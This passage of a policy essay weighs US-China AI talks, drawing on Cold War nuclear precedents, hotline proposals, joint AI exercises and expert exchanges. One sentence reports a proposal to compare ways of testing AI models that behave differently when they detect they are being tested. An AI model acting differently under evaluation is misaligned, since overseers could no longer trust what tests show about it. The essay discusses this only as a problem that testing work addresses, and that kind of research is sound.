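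But China has had nuclear scares. Besides the American threats of the 1950s, Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack in 1969, after border clashes that spring. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership during the fighting, but the Chinese operator refused to connect him. Six months later Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing's airport, and border negotiations followed. Fear helped bring about these talks, but China did not develop a lasting habit of answering calls in a crisis.

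China's long practice of storing warheads apart from missiles also shows more caution than McGuire implies. China learned to fear accidents and attacks but did not conclude that it should discuss them with its enemy. Secrecy and a weak position may explain this better than inexperience does.

The events of 2026 suggest that a scare short of war can have some effect. Mythos led to an agreement to talk within five weeks, after nearly two years without official AI talks. David Edelman, on the American side of a conversation in Geneva, said that "mutual anxiety" about AI and national security seems to unite the two countries (Brookings, 2026). So far, this anxiety has led only to a dialogue and a promised channel, much as the missile crisis led to a hotline and a partial test ban long before any limits on missiles.

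Exercises are a safer way to learn than waiting for a more frightening incident, since the missile crisis could easily have ended in war. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao has proposed that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises based on AI scenarios. Officials could act out an exchange like Jiang's and discover, for example, that no one on the Chinese side had authority to answer. They would probably learn less than from a real crisis, but they could correct the mistake before one happened.

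### Americans who want less than arms control

Many American supporters of dialogue want even less than Jiang. MacCarthy and Schonander favor regular exchanges between technical experts, without bargaining, a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Each country would explain how it tests for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and would adopt the other's methods only if it found them useful. They reject industry analyst Paul Triolo's proposal to define red lines and set up a crisis mechanism, because they think the next phase of talks can't achieve that much.

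They would also keep export controls, open models and access to American AI out of the talks. This protects China against one thing it fears, that Washington will use safety as a reason to restrict Chinese open models. But it also excludes the subject Chinese diplomats most wanted to raise in Geneva. Beijing may wonder what it would gain by describing its safety work to a country that still restricts its access to chips.

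*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, an American think tank that favors limited government, recommends talking with China but signing nothing. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned in 1934 after its rivals had built their navies around the limits, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. Both examples concern limits on weapons, so they are weak evidence against a hotline. R Street values the Cold War hotline and would welcome crisis channels with China.

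The same group is uneasy about Bessent's role because the Treasury has no expertise in AI safety and financial officials may want an impressive agreement to announce. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, is equally doubtful about limits. When he was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he said, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data they would need.

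Others at the event proposed small first steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which each side would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Chan also stressed that official talks give Chinese experts a "green light from the top", the permission that Freeman says Chinese officers lack.

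A hotline needs somewhat more than MacCarthy and Schonander would accept. The two sides must agree on what counts as an incident and who must report it, or the person answering the phone will not know whether he is supposed to speak. Such rules would be shared norms, though they would not limit either country's AI.

Americans and Chinese also disagree about where to begin. CNAS considers military AI the easiest subject to make progress on, because both countries want to avoid an accidental war, and it wants working-level experts to define human control of nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" and a common definition of the threats serious enough to slow development. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks. He thinks the militaries should first promote the principle they already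 share.
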